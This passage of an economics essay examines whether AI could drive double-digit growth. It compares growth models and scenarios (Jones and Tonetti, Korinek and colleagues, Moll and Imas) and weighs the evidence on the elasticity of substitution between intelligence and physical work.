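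When Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, so growth settles at a steady rate. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1, because each round is larger.

The value of 0.95 comes from the calibration to the whole private business sector, in which AI is treated as a continuation of past automation. With this value, the steady growth rate is 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches it so slowly that growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

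The near-term estimates are more robust than the long-term ones. A Φ of 0.9 would lower the eventual growth rate from 19 to 9 percent, and in Jones and Tonetti's January draft the feedback was strong enough to make growth explode. But the estimate of extra income in 2060 was 19 percent in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in the slides Jones presented in May. He uses self-driving cars to show how slowly a task can pass from people to machines. The US defense research agency DARPA held a robot car race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

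In this calibration, GDP looks the same in all three long-run cases for the next 75 years, even though growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent in one and income becomes infinite in another. People still did about 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and machines were taking over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Whether the last 3 percent of tasks can be automated matters only once the human share has fallen close to 3 percent. That would take more than a century at the 2023 pace, but it takes less time in the simulation because automation speeds up. If this calibration is right, growth statistics can't show until around the end of this century whether intelligence saturation is true in the long run.

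In the other calibration, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. This makes Φ about 2. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls back to half a percent here too. Even with feedback this strong, the explosion takes about 40 years from the start of the simulation, because σ is low and the last human tasks hold back everything else.

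The dates need some care, since growth in this calibration is already 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend. They are easier to defend as a count of years from whenever machines everywhere start improving like computers. The numbers have also moved upward since March. The slides by Jones show growth reaching 13 percent in this case, which Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later account of the work, dates to 2040. (The post reports a σ of 0.2 and disputes the result, because its author expects capable robots much sooner.)

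### How the Anthropic Institute's scenarios reach 15 percent

Charles Jones is also one of the economists behind the scenarios that the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published in September 2026. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP grows by 15 percent a year by 2030. They also treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, so it isn't obvious how the economy reaches that growth rate decades earlier than in Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration.

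The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how much firms use it, and whether it replaces people or helps them.

| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving when they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
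| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and that firms use it for a tenth of the work in those tasks, or about 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share rises to 30 percent in three and a half years. Nine tenths of this use replaces workers, so machines take over roughly 9 percent of the remaining human work each year. This is about five times the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business and twice their rate for computers, though the two papers define tasks somewhat differently.

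The elasticity of substitution has surprisingly little effect on the result. The next table shows the model's solutions for 2030 when one part of the extreme scenario changes at a time, assuming that every displaced worker has found a new job.

| Version of the extreme scenario | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| As published, but with everyone employed | +43% |
| σ = 0.3 | +42% |
| σ = 0.9 | +48% |
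| Capital supply responds a third as strongly to higher returns | +29% |
| AI replaces workers only as often as in the modest scenario, and as many new tasks appear | +24% |
| AI's reach, use and cost savings as in the substantial scenario | +12% |

Complementarity limits output when one input is hundreds or thousands of times as plentiful as before. In the extreme scenario, AI makes a task about 2.2 times cheaper, which is nowhere near enough for the ceiling to matter. Most of the gain comes from moving a large amount of work from people to machines, so that people can do other things. (The published figure of 32 percent is lower than 43 percent mainly because many displaced workers are still looking for a job in 2030.)

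In the version with everyone employed, the economy has about two thirds more capital by 2030 than it would have without AI, a difference worth more than two years of GDP. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a more responsive capital supply than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify this by pointing out that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and firms can build in a year or two. That is reasonable for a single data center, but I am less sure it holds for a two-thirds increase in the whole capital stock, because the people and materials that build data centers belong to the slow-growing physical sector.

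The growth in this scenario does not depend on a research boom. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because research budgets grow only in line with GDP and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model also leaves out any feedback from research to the abilities of AI. It leaves out robots too, so AI can reach at most the 62 percent of work that is cognitive. The 15 percent growth rate reflects AI's spread through that work, and it would have to fall once the spread was complete, unless robots or better research took over as sources of growth.

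Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The result depends heavily on how quickly AI is adopted. Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI which "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. He expects the next year or two to show how quickly capabilities, use and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the model, however, the scenarios only diverge strongly after 2027.

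### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding but still think economic growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

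Moll and Imas advise readers to think about levels of income before growth rates. Even doubling incomes in 15 years would require growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than double the usual rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

They don't claim that theory rules this out. A slightly extended textbook growth model produces an explosion quite easily, because machines that can replace labor also remove labor as a bottleneck. Their objection is that such models need five assumptions to hold together:

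- Automation is fast and spreads through the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large part of their income on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The growth-rate rule implies that fast economic growth depends on people continuing to spend on automated products. If everything that people still have to produce grows by 2 percent a year, then for the whole economy to grow by 10 percent, automated products would have to grow by about 29 percent a year if they receive 30 percent of spending, by 82 percent if they receive 10 percent, and by 162 percent if they receive 5 percent. Rapid progress therefore reduces its own effect on growth if it makes these products so cheap that people spend less on them in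 total.

Moll and Imas list several places where the money could go instead: work too messy for machines to take over completely, services that customers buy because of their relationship with the provider, and land and other scarce physical inputs. A household that saves $200 a month because AI has replaced its accountant and tutor might spend the money on rent and restaurant meals, and the economy's growth would then depend more on housing and restaurants. This depends on what people want to buy, so it could happen even if factories could easily substitute one input for another. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to produce nearly everything people want, or people to want much more of what it already produces.

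Their list is somewhat too strict for a short burst of growth. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from automated research, so a few exceptional years don't require explosive technology growth, though it matters far more for lasting growth. But the scenario depends on very fast automation and investment, and Moll and Imas have good reasons to doubt both.

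They have also bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than the claim in their essay, because they would still win it if growth reached 12 percent, which would contradict the essay. Even in the extreme scenario, growth only reaches about 15 percent by 2030.

### Demand as a limit

Everything so far has concerned what the economy can produce. Output could also stall because too few people have the money to buy more.

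Automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, simulates this in a model with two kinds of households that spend different shares of their income. In one scenario of the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, firms expect the market for AI-produced goods to shrink, so they decide that automating the next task isn't worth the expense. Productivity then stalls even though the technology to raise it exists. The BIS working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, October 2026) describes the same problem as a shift of output from consumption to investment, which could leave AI innovators with too few consumers to earn back their costs.

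The consumer market can grow even as workers' share of income falls, provided output grows enough. Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners of capital spend 50 percent. If workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, as it does in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, consumption falls from 74 to about 68 percent of output. If output also rises by 32 percent, total consumption still goes up by about a fifth. But firms have to invest before the extra income exists, and each may hold back if it expects the others to do so. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model, so output in the extreme scenario is somewhat higher than it would be with the feedback included.

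Weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, found in several models that the economy shrinks only under extreme assumptions, although displaced workers who spend less could push growth toward the low end of current forecasts. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show that central banks could turn a slump caused by AI into a boom by lowering interest rates, though AI also makes it harder in the short run to combine low inflation with high employment.

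A demand bottleneck and intelligence saturation could look similar in GDP figures, because in both cases AI keeps improving while output barely rises, but they need different remedies. Government payments can help when people lack the money to buy what AI could produce, but in a city with too few nurses and electricians, the same payments would mostly raise the price of nursing and electrical work.

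## How strongly the two sectors depend on each other: estimates of the elasticity

Whether and when AI's contribution to output levels off depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between intelligence and physical output, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu take their value of 0.6 from research on capital and labor in US manufacturing. They reason that machines and buildings resemble the physical side of production, while workers resemble the intelligence side.

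The main models published in 2026 still assume a value for the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 between tasks, which goes back to a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 and, like Kording and Marinescu, base their choice on substitution between capital and labor. Much of the debate therefore rests on estimates of something somewhat different from the elasticity between the two sectors.

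### How economists estimate an elasticity

Suppose two factories make the same tables in cities where wages differ by 10 percent, while machines cost the same in both. If the factory in the expensive city uses 6 percent more machinery per worker, σ is about 0.6. With data on many factories, economists fit the line

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r)

where K/L is capital per worker, w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. The slope of the line is σ.

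This works only if the difference in wages causes the difference in machinery. A city may have high wages because its factories have excellent machines, and then the slope partly reflects the machines' effect on wages. Economists therefore look for wage differences with an outside cause, such as a boom in another local industry that competes for the same workers.

Shares of spending are a quicker way to check whether σ is above or below 1. In the example, labor costs 10 percent more, but the factory has only 6 percent more machinery per worker, so a larger share of its budget goes to labor. As with the two sectors, the input that becomes relatively cheaper takes a smaller share of spending if σ is below 1 and a larger share if σ is above 1.

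### What the estimates for capital and labor say

The value of 0.6 comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), which uses data on individual US plants to estimate σ for manufacturing as a whole. It estimates that σ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has declined slightly since 1970.

Raval and Oberfield build their estimate for the sector up from individual plants because a whole sector can substitute capital for labor in ways that no single plant does. When wages rise, plants that use a lot of labor have to raise their prices more than highly automated ones. Some customers switch to the automated plants, so the sector uses more capital per worker even if no plant has bought new machines. In an earlier version of the paper, they show that the sector's σ is a weighted average of the elasticity inside plants and the elasticity of demand (how strongly customers respond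 to prices). Demand gets more weight when plants differ more in how much capital they use. With an elasticity of 0.4 inside plants, a demand elasticity of 3 and a weight of 10 percent on demand (all invented numbers), the sector's σ would be 0.66.

Young (2025), whom Jones and Tonetti cite, finds an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 with a production function that also includes the materials and services firms buy from one another. Jones and Tonetti also rely on a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022), who arrive at a mean of 0.3, although the estimates in the studies they reviewed average about 0.9. They attribute the difference to selective publication, comparisons between countries, and estimates that leave out how firms choose their capital. Because the correction is large, the 0.3 depends heavily on their judgment about which methods are sound.

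The best-known dissent is Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). They compare long-run trends across countries and find that labor's share of income fell more where investment goods, such as machines and computers, became cheaper faster. This implies a σ above 1, which they estimate at about 1.25. But other forces, such as trade or the growing market power of large firms, may have lowered labor's share at the same time, and Gechert and colleagues think cross-country comparisons push estimates up. Most of the evidence favors a capital–labor elasticity below 1, but economists have not settled the matter.

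### Whether the 0.6 fits the two sectors

Capital and labor are poor stand-ins for physical and intelligence work. In a car plant, the software that schedules the assembly line counts as capital but does intelligence work, while the people who fit the seats count as labor but do physical work. When the plant replaces a welder with a welding robot, capital replaces labor, but the work is physical either way, so the change is not evidence of how easily physical and intelligence work replace each other.

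Kording and Marinescu use the elasticity estimate of 0.6 twice. Within the physical sector, they use it for how easily machines replace physical workers, which counts labor as physical. They also use it for how easily physical output replaces intelligence output between the sectors, which treats labor as a stand-in for intelligence. The same estimate can't support both uses equally well.

The sample is narrow too. Manufacturing produces only about a tenth of US GDP, and plant data don't cover hospitals, schools or restaurants. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing countries, cites Oberfield and Raval's range but cautions that it applies to traditional capital, not AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) objects more broadly that an economy-wide elasticity mixes so many types of capital that it is weak evidence about AI,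 and that it can differ substantially from the elasticity in a single firm or sector.

These problems could push the estimate in either direction. If much of the measured substitution is robots replacing physical labor, and machines replace physical labor more easily than thinking replaces machinery, the right σ is below 0.6. But a study of factories misses most of the ways consumers can replace a physical product with a virtual one, such as watching a concert at home, so the right σ could be higher.

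The best defense of 0.6 is that it was the middle of a respectable range and that Kording and Marinescu also tried 0.5 and 0.9. It is a sensible placeholder, but the ceiling they calculated with it is not an empirical finding, especially since the ceiling is much higher at 0.9.

### Why σ between tasks may be lower still

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor as an upper limit on σ between tasks. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent and a warehouse responds in two ways. It relies more on tasks that machines already do, for instance by adding conveyor belts, which raises capital per worker by 3 percent. It also buys a machine to label parcels, a task people used to do by hand, which raises capital per worker by another 3 percent.

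Half of the 6 percent rise came from automating a task, so σ between tasks is only 0.3. An economist who looks only at capital and labor would count the whole rise and report a σ of 0.6. By this reasoning, 0.6 is too high for Kording and Marinescu's model, which already accounts for automation separately.

The argument also weakens Karabarbounis and Neiman's dissent. Even if the capital–labor elasticity is 1.25, as they estimate, tasks can still be strong complements, because firms can raise that elasticity above 1 by continuing to automate tasks. Their estimate is a bigger problem for anyone who applies the capital–labor elasticity directly to the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu's model would have no ceiling if it used 1.25 instead of 0.6.

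We can't tell from an upper limit how far below it the true value lies. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which equals the mean from Gechert and colleagues, so by Jones and Tonetti's own argument the right value could be lower. That argument concerns tasks in production and doesn't cover how consumers respond when virtual products get cheap.

### Longer periods and the whole economy

Substitution usually gets easier with time. If online banking suddenly becomes much cheaper to run, a bank with 200 branches can't shift much of its business online this year, because it has signed leases and many of its customers like to talk to a teller. Over twenty years it can let the leases run out and redesign its accounts for people who never visit, while new banks open with no branches at all. Estimates of σ would therefore be very low in a one-year study of the bank and higher in a twenty-year study of the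 industry.

The ceiling on output depends on the long-run elasticity. Some capital–labor estimates come fairly close to it because they compare plants in cities where wages have differed for decades, so the plants have had time to adjust. But substitution doesn't always get easier with time. Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity has fallen slightly over fifty years, and Kording and Marinescu expect that as automation advances, the remaining intelligence tasks will be harder to replace with automated ones.

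Raval and Oberfield's weighted average can also be applied to the two sectors of the whole economy. It then combines how easily producers substitute between physical and intelligence work with how easily buyers switch between products that use a lot of one or the other. Products differ far more in their mix of the two than factories do in their use of capital. Tax software, for example, is almost all intelligence work, and a haircut is almost all physical work. Buyers' choices should therefore get much more weight than they do in manufacturing.

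Buyers also switch less readily between the two sectors than between similar goods. A shop can easily order its shirts from another factory, but someone who needs a haircut can't use cheaper tax software instead. If the elasticity is 0.4 for producers and 0.7 for buyers, the weighted average lies between them, and because it is below 1, output has a ceiling. The average can exceed 1 only if at least one of the two does. This may be most likely to happen if people willingly spend less on restaurants and travel once games and virtual company become good and cheap enough.

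### Occupations, goods and services

Several estimates are for things that resemble the two sectors more closely than capital and labor do. Kording and Marinescu use two of them inside the intelligence sector: Broda and Weinstein's for similar traded goods, and Goos, Manning and Salomons' for occupations.

| What the study compares | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Similar traded goods (Broda and Weinstein) | 2.2 |
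| Occupations (Goos, Manning and Salomons) | 0.9 |
| Three broad groups of occupations (Humlum) | about 0.5 |

The broader the categories, the lower the estimate, which makes sense because the closest substitutes for a product or a skill usually fall into the same broad category. Intelligence and physical work are about as broad as categories get, so the pattern suggests a σ well below 1. But the pattern is based on only three numbers, and Korinek and colleagues cite a study of occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel as an example of estimates above 1.

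Research on consumer spending gives some evidence about buyers. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi (2013) estimated how easily US households substitute between farm products, manufactured goods and services. They found a σ of about 0.85 when they sorted spending by the final product bought, and close to zero when they sorted it by the industries that added the value. For example, a shirt from a shop is a manufactured good under the first method, while the second counts the part of its price earned by the shop and the trucking company as services.

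Sorting products by the work behind them is closer to Kording and Marinescu's scheme, and it gives the lower estimate. Its boundary still differs from theirs, since nursing and accounting are both services but belong to different sectors in their scheme. Both estimates are below 1, which is evidence against the idea that buyers switch easily, but the data come from decades when few physical products had a convincing virtual alternative.

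A comparison between remote and in-person services would be closer still, but there is little evidence on it. Epoch AI's values of σ for remote and other work, from 0.5 to 10, are scenario assumptions. Remote teaching had poor results during the pandemic, but that could be because it is less productive per hour, even if σ is high. If two remote hours can always replace one classroom hour, for example, the two are perfect substitutes. They are complements only if each further remote hour helps less, as might happen with a six-year-old who needs somebody to keep them at the desk. To tell these cases apart, we would need to see how learning changes as schools vary the mix of remote and classroom hours.

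### Computing power and researchers

AI companies face a similar problem when they try to improve their algorithms. Researchers supply ideas, and computing power lets them run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ between researchers and computing power using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If σ is above 1, many more researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, they can't, because their ideas have to wait for computing power to test them.

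Their first estimate uses the same equation as the furniture example, with computing power for research in place of machinery. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. This means a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing goes with about 2.6 percent more computing per employee.

The second estimate assumes that an experiment is useful only if it is not much smaller than the company's best models, so it measures computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. If a company has ten times as much computing power but its best model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the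 model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether researchers need a given amount of computing or a given number of large experiments. Random noise doesn't explain the difference, since even with the wider of Whitfill and Wu's margins of error, the first result stays above 1 and the second below it.

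There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, which is too few to settle this. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they set it to a third of training computing everywhere, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they point out, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training computing on both sides of the second regression, so that regression's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence that it is right.

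Better data may come from AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, asks them to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research. Those figures would replace the assumed third and show whether computing's share of the budget rises or falls as computing gets cheaper.

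Even a precise answer would only partly apply to the economy, because Kording and Marinescu count both researchers and computing power as inputs to the intelligence sector. It would fit Growiec and colleagues' scheme better, since they count chips as hardware, and it would show whether thinking can replace experiments in at least one industry.

### What computers' share of income shows

Computing provides an indirect test because it has already become extremely abundant. Computers' share of US private business income rose during the dot-com boom and has since fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computing and everything else were substitutes, the share should have kept growing as computers got cheaper, so Jones and Tonetti take the decline as evidence that σ is below 1.

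The direction of the change supports them, but its size is puzzling. For a fixed set of uses, the ratio of computers' income to all other income should be proportional to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1 − σ. If that price halves every two years, as Kording and Marinescu report for computing in general, it falls about 5,800-fold in 25 years.

| σ | Computers' share after 25 years, starting from 4.3% |
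|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.96 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.3% |

Taken literally, the fall in computers' share to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.96, which is so close to 1 that any ceiling would be irrelevant in practice. If the price of useful computing fell by only 15 percent a year, σ would still be about 0.91. If σ were 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti, computers' share would have almost disappeared.

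They can explain this, because in their model machines keep taking over new tasks. In 2000, people did not use computers to stream films, hail taxis or recognize faces at passport control. New uses raise computers' share, so if it fell anyway, complementarity must have lowered it by more than the 1.3 points. The fall is therefore evidence that σ is below 1, but we can't tell how far below without knowing how fast the new uses arrived. The late 1990s fit this explanation too, because a burst of new uses can raise the share for some years even when σ is low.

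The decline in computers' share may have other explanations, which would weaken the case for complements. As people get richer, they may spend relatively more on things like health care and housing for reasons unrelated to the price of computers. Some income may also have moved from machines to software and data, which would lower the share of computers without lowering the share of computing as a whole. And the decline is only about half as large when measured from 3.7 percent, the level before the dot-com boom, instead of from the boom's peak, when companies had bought more equipment than they could use profitably.

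The share is partly an estimate. Most firms own their computers and pay no rent for them, so statisticians have to infer how much income the machines generate, usually from their value, depreciation and the general return on capital.

### Whether the AI boom has reversed the decline

Jones and Tonetti's figures come from a 2024 release by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they don't cover the AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026. Jones showed the same decline in his May 2026 talk. It is unclear whether the share has started to rise since then, but a plausible amount of investment could reverse the decline.

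Suppose a dollar's worth of computers has to earn about 40 cents a year, because the machines become outdated quickly and investors want a return. For computers' share of private business income to rise from 3.0 percent back to 4.3 percent, they would have to earn another 1.3 percent of that income. That would take additional computers worth a little over 3 percent of a year's income, on top of replacing old ones. A few years of heavy spending on data centers could plausibly add that much.

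A higher share would not show that intelligence and physical output are substitutes, though. Statisticians usually assign new machines a normal return whether or not they earn one, so the measured share can rise during a boom that later disappoints investors. Even if the earnings are real, they could come from new uses, as AI takes over work that people did in 2024. Stronger evidence for substitutes would be a share that keeps rising for many years while computing gets cheaper, including in uses that AI has already taken over completely. A share that peaks and then falls, as it did after 2000, would be further evidence that the two are complements.

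### A study that could measure the right σ

The computer share is hard to interpret because prices and uses changed together. An experiment could change only the price. Health care would be a good place to start because it combines a lot of intelligence work, such as reading scans and planning treatment, with a lot of physical work, such as nursing and surgery.

A government or foundation could randomly assign several dozen regions to different subsidy levels, making remote services cheaper for clinics in some regions than in others. Clinics everywhere would have access to the same services, from the same AI systems and remote specialists, so differences between regions would not come from AI being able to do more in some of them. The subsidy should apply to the finished service, such as a scan that somebody has read and checked, because computing alone may be too small a part of a clinic's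 costs for a subsidy on it to change the clinic's behavior.

Researchers would then record how much remote and in-person care each region uses. If remote care becomes 90 percent cheaper relative to in-person care, these are the changes to expect:

| σ | Remote care relative to in-person care | Spending on remote care relative to in-person care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | Falls by 80% |
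| 0.6 | 4 times | Falls by 60% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.33 | 21 times | Roughly doubles |

The last column is useful because spending is easier to measure than the amount of care, and the column alone shows whether σ is above or below 1. The rows also differ enough to tell apart in imperfect data.

The subsidy should cover whole regions rather than single clinics, so that patients can switch between clinics and online providers and the study captures buyers' choices as well as producers'. It should last perhaps ten years, with a binding promise at the start, because no hospital will redesign its buildings and staffing around a subsidy that may end next year. Results after one year and after ten would give a short-run and a long-run σ from the same experiment.

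Health care alone can't represent the economy, so researchers would also need similar studies of education, construction and retail, and research on how people divide their spending between these industries. Each study should include some regions where remote services are free. In the health care study, clinics in those regions could use as much intelligence as they wanted, and researchers could see whether the number of patients each nurse and surgeon treats successfully levels off or keeps rising as the services improve.

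## What the evidence shows about returns to more intelligence

Until somebody runs experiments like these, the case for saturation must rest on evidence that researchers collected for other purposes. Kording and Marinescu draw on four kinds: the pay of very able people, the falling productivity of research, the modest effect of computers on growth, and the small time savings from early chatbots. All four fit their thesis, but extra intelligence can add less than expected for reasons other than a scarce complement. People may be slow to adopt a technology, the remaining problems may be harder, or the statistics may miss part of the gain.

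### Ability and pay

Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) compared the earnings of Swedish men with their cognitive ability. Higher earners were generally more able, but among the top 3 percent, ability declined slightly as earnings rose. Kording and Marinescu take this as a sign of decreasing returns to individual intelligence.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because it gives the average ability of people with a certain income, while returns to ability concern the average income of people with a certain ability. Suppose every extra IQ point adds $1,000 a year at every level, and a lottery pays a few people $1 million. The winners fill the top of the income distribution, and their average IQ is 100. Ability then seems to stop mattering at the top, although each IQ point still adds $1,000. Inherited firms and lucky timing could have the same effect in real data.

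Kording and Marinescu's other example is the psychologist Lewis Terman's study of children with IQs above 140. The children did reasonably well, but not all had great success, and Terman's team had tested and rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes. Warne and colleagues (2020), the source cited for the rejections, attribute them to the rarity of Nobel laureates and to Terman's very high threshold. Those reasons concern the difficulty of identifying future laureates and have little to do with returns to intelligence. Neither study varied a complement to intelligence, for instance by giving some of the able people better laboratories, so even if returns do diminish, we can't tell why.

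### Falling research productivity

Research productivity is the growth that a given amount of research effort produces. If it takes twice as many researchers to keep crop yields rising at the same rate, research productivity has halved. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that it declines by about 5 percent a year for the US economy as a whole. Kording and Marinescu cite that paper but write that the decline is 8 to 10 percent a year across all fields, which is close to the paper's results for samples of individual firms. Research productivity halves about every 13 years at 5 percent, and every seven or eight years at 9 percent.

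Even 5 percent a year is a steep decline, but it doesn't have to come from a bottleneck. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, keeps the two possibilities apart:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (combined output of all research tasks)

Z is the level that a technology has reached, and ζ (zeta) is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether further advances get easier or harder as Z rises. (It is unrelated to the Φ in Jones and Tonetti's growth model.) Bottlenecks enter through the last term, which combines the tasks in a CES function. Research productivity can therefore fall because of φ alone, as the easier discoveries are used up, even when every task is amply supplied.

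Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as the number of researchers that research spending could have hired. That spending pays for equipment and laboratories as well as salaries, so physical inputs could grow along with the thinking, which also makes a missing complement less likely.

Kording and Marinescu add that the productivity of medical research has fallen since at least the 1980s, even though laboratories got far more computing power. This may not be a sign of saturation, because researchers presumably dealt with the easier diseases first. By contrast, patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s. They read this as a sign that intelligence is better at improving intelligence than at improving physical things. But Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

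Benjamin Jones instead attributes the slowdown to the burden of knowledge, meaning that as knowledge accumulates, one person can master a shrinking share of it. If he is right, AI has more to offer than extra researchers did, because it can draw on many specialties at once. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, expects AI to reverse the slowdown for a similar reason, that it can do things human researchers can't, even in groups. The slowdown therefore supports opposite forecasts about AI, depending on what caused it.

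### Computers and growth

Information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, according to the studies that Kording and Marinescu review. Ten years at that rate would make a country about 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, which they consider a substantial gain. But that gain is tiny compared with the improvement in the technology itself, whose performance doubled every two years.

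The size of information technology's contribution to growth is weak evidence about saturation. If the technology earns 4 percent of income and its quantity grows by 25 percent a year, it adds one percentage point to annual growth, whether it complements other inputs or substitutes for them. The decline in computers' share of income since the dot-com boom is better evidence, though still ambiguous.

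Some benefits of computing also do not show up in the statistics. A family that stops buying encyclopedias and road maps because it can look things up online becomes better informed, but its spending on reference works falls to zero. Many firms also had to reorganize their work before computers helped them much, so part of the gain came long after they bought the computers.

### Early chatbots, and what scientists report now

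In trials with particular tasks or occupations, generative AI raised productivity by 15 to 56 percent. Kording and Marinescu contrast this with two broader studies. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time and that adoption had no effect on employment in their firms. Bick and colleagues (2025) interviewed US adults in August and November 2024. Users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent across the whole workforce.

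The 1.4 percent figure for the US is 26 percent of the 5.4 percent figure, as it would be if about three quarters of workers weren't using the tools, so a bottleneck isn't needed to explain the gap. Slow adoption also explains why, as Kording and Marinescu mention, only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, since a tool can't reach the limit of its usefulness at a firm that hasn't managed to install it.

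These studies are also dated, since they mostly describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. That is about 17 percent of a 40-hour week, three times what US users reported in 2024. The comparison is rough, because scientists use AI more than most other occupations and people are not very good at estimating how much time they saved, but at least in this group, the savings are no longer just a few percent.

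To show that returns saturate, researchers would need a different kind of study. They would have to follow the same workers through several generations of models, with the workers' equipment unchanged, and check whether each new generation adds a smaller gain than the last.

### How AI use differs between research tasks

Research offers a better test than the economy as a whole because fields differ widely in how much physical work they need. A statistician can do nearly everything on a computer, while a chemist has to run physical experiments. If physical work is the bottleneck, AI should speed up statistics far more than chemistry.

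Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a report led by the economists Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, combines 207,049 research sessions with the company's model Claude, a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. The sessions date from August and September 2026. A language model assigned each one to a field and to one of 7,262 research tasks, for which a separate dataset estimates how many hours researchers spend. The developer forum PyTorchKR gives these figures in its summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026):

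| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of sessions with the coding tool Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Scientists use Claude least for the 20 percent of tasks that AI is least able to do, which include most physical tasks. This broad pattern is more reliable than the result for any single task, because the classifier identified the right task in only 69 percent of 5,000 artificial test transcripts and the right field in 83 percent.

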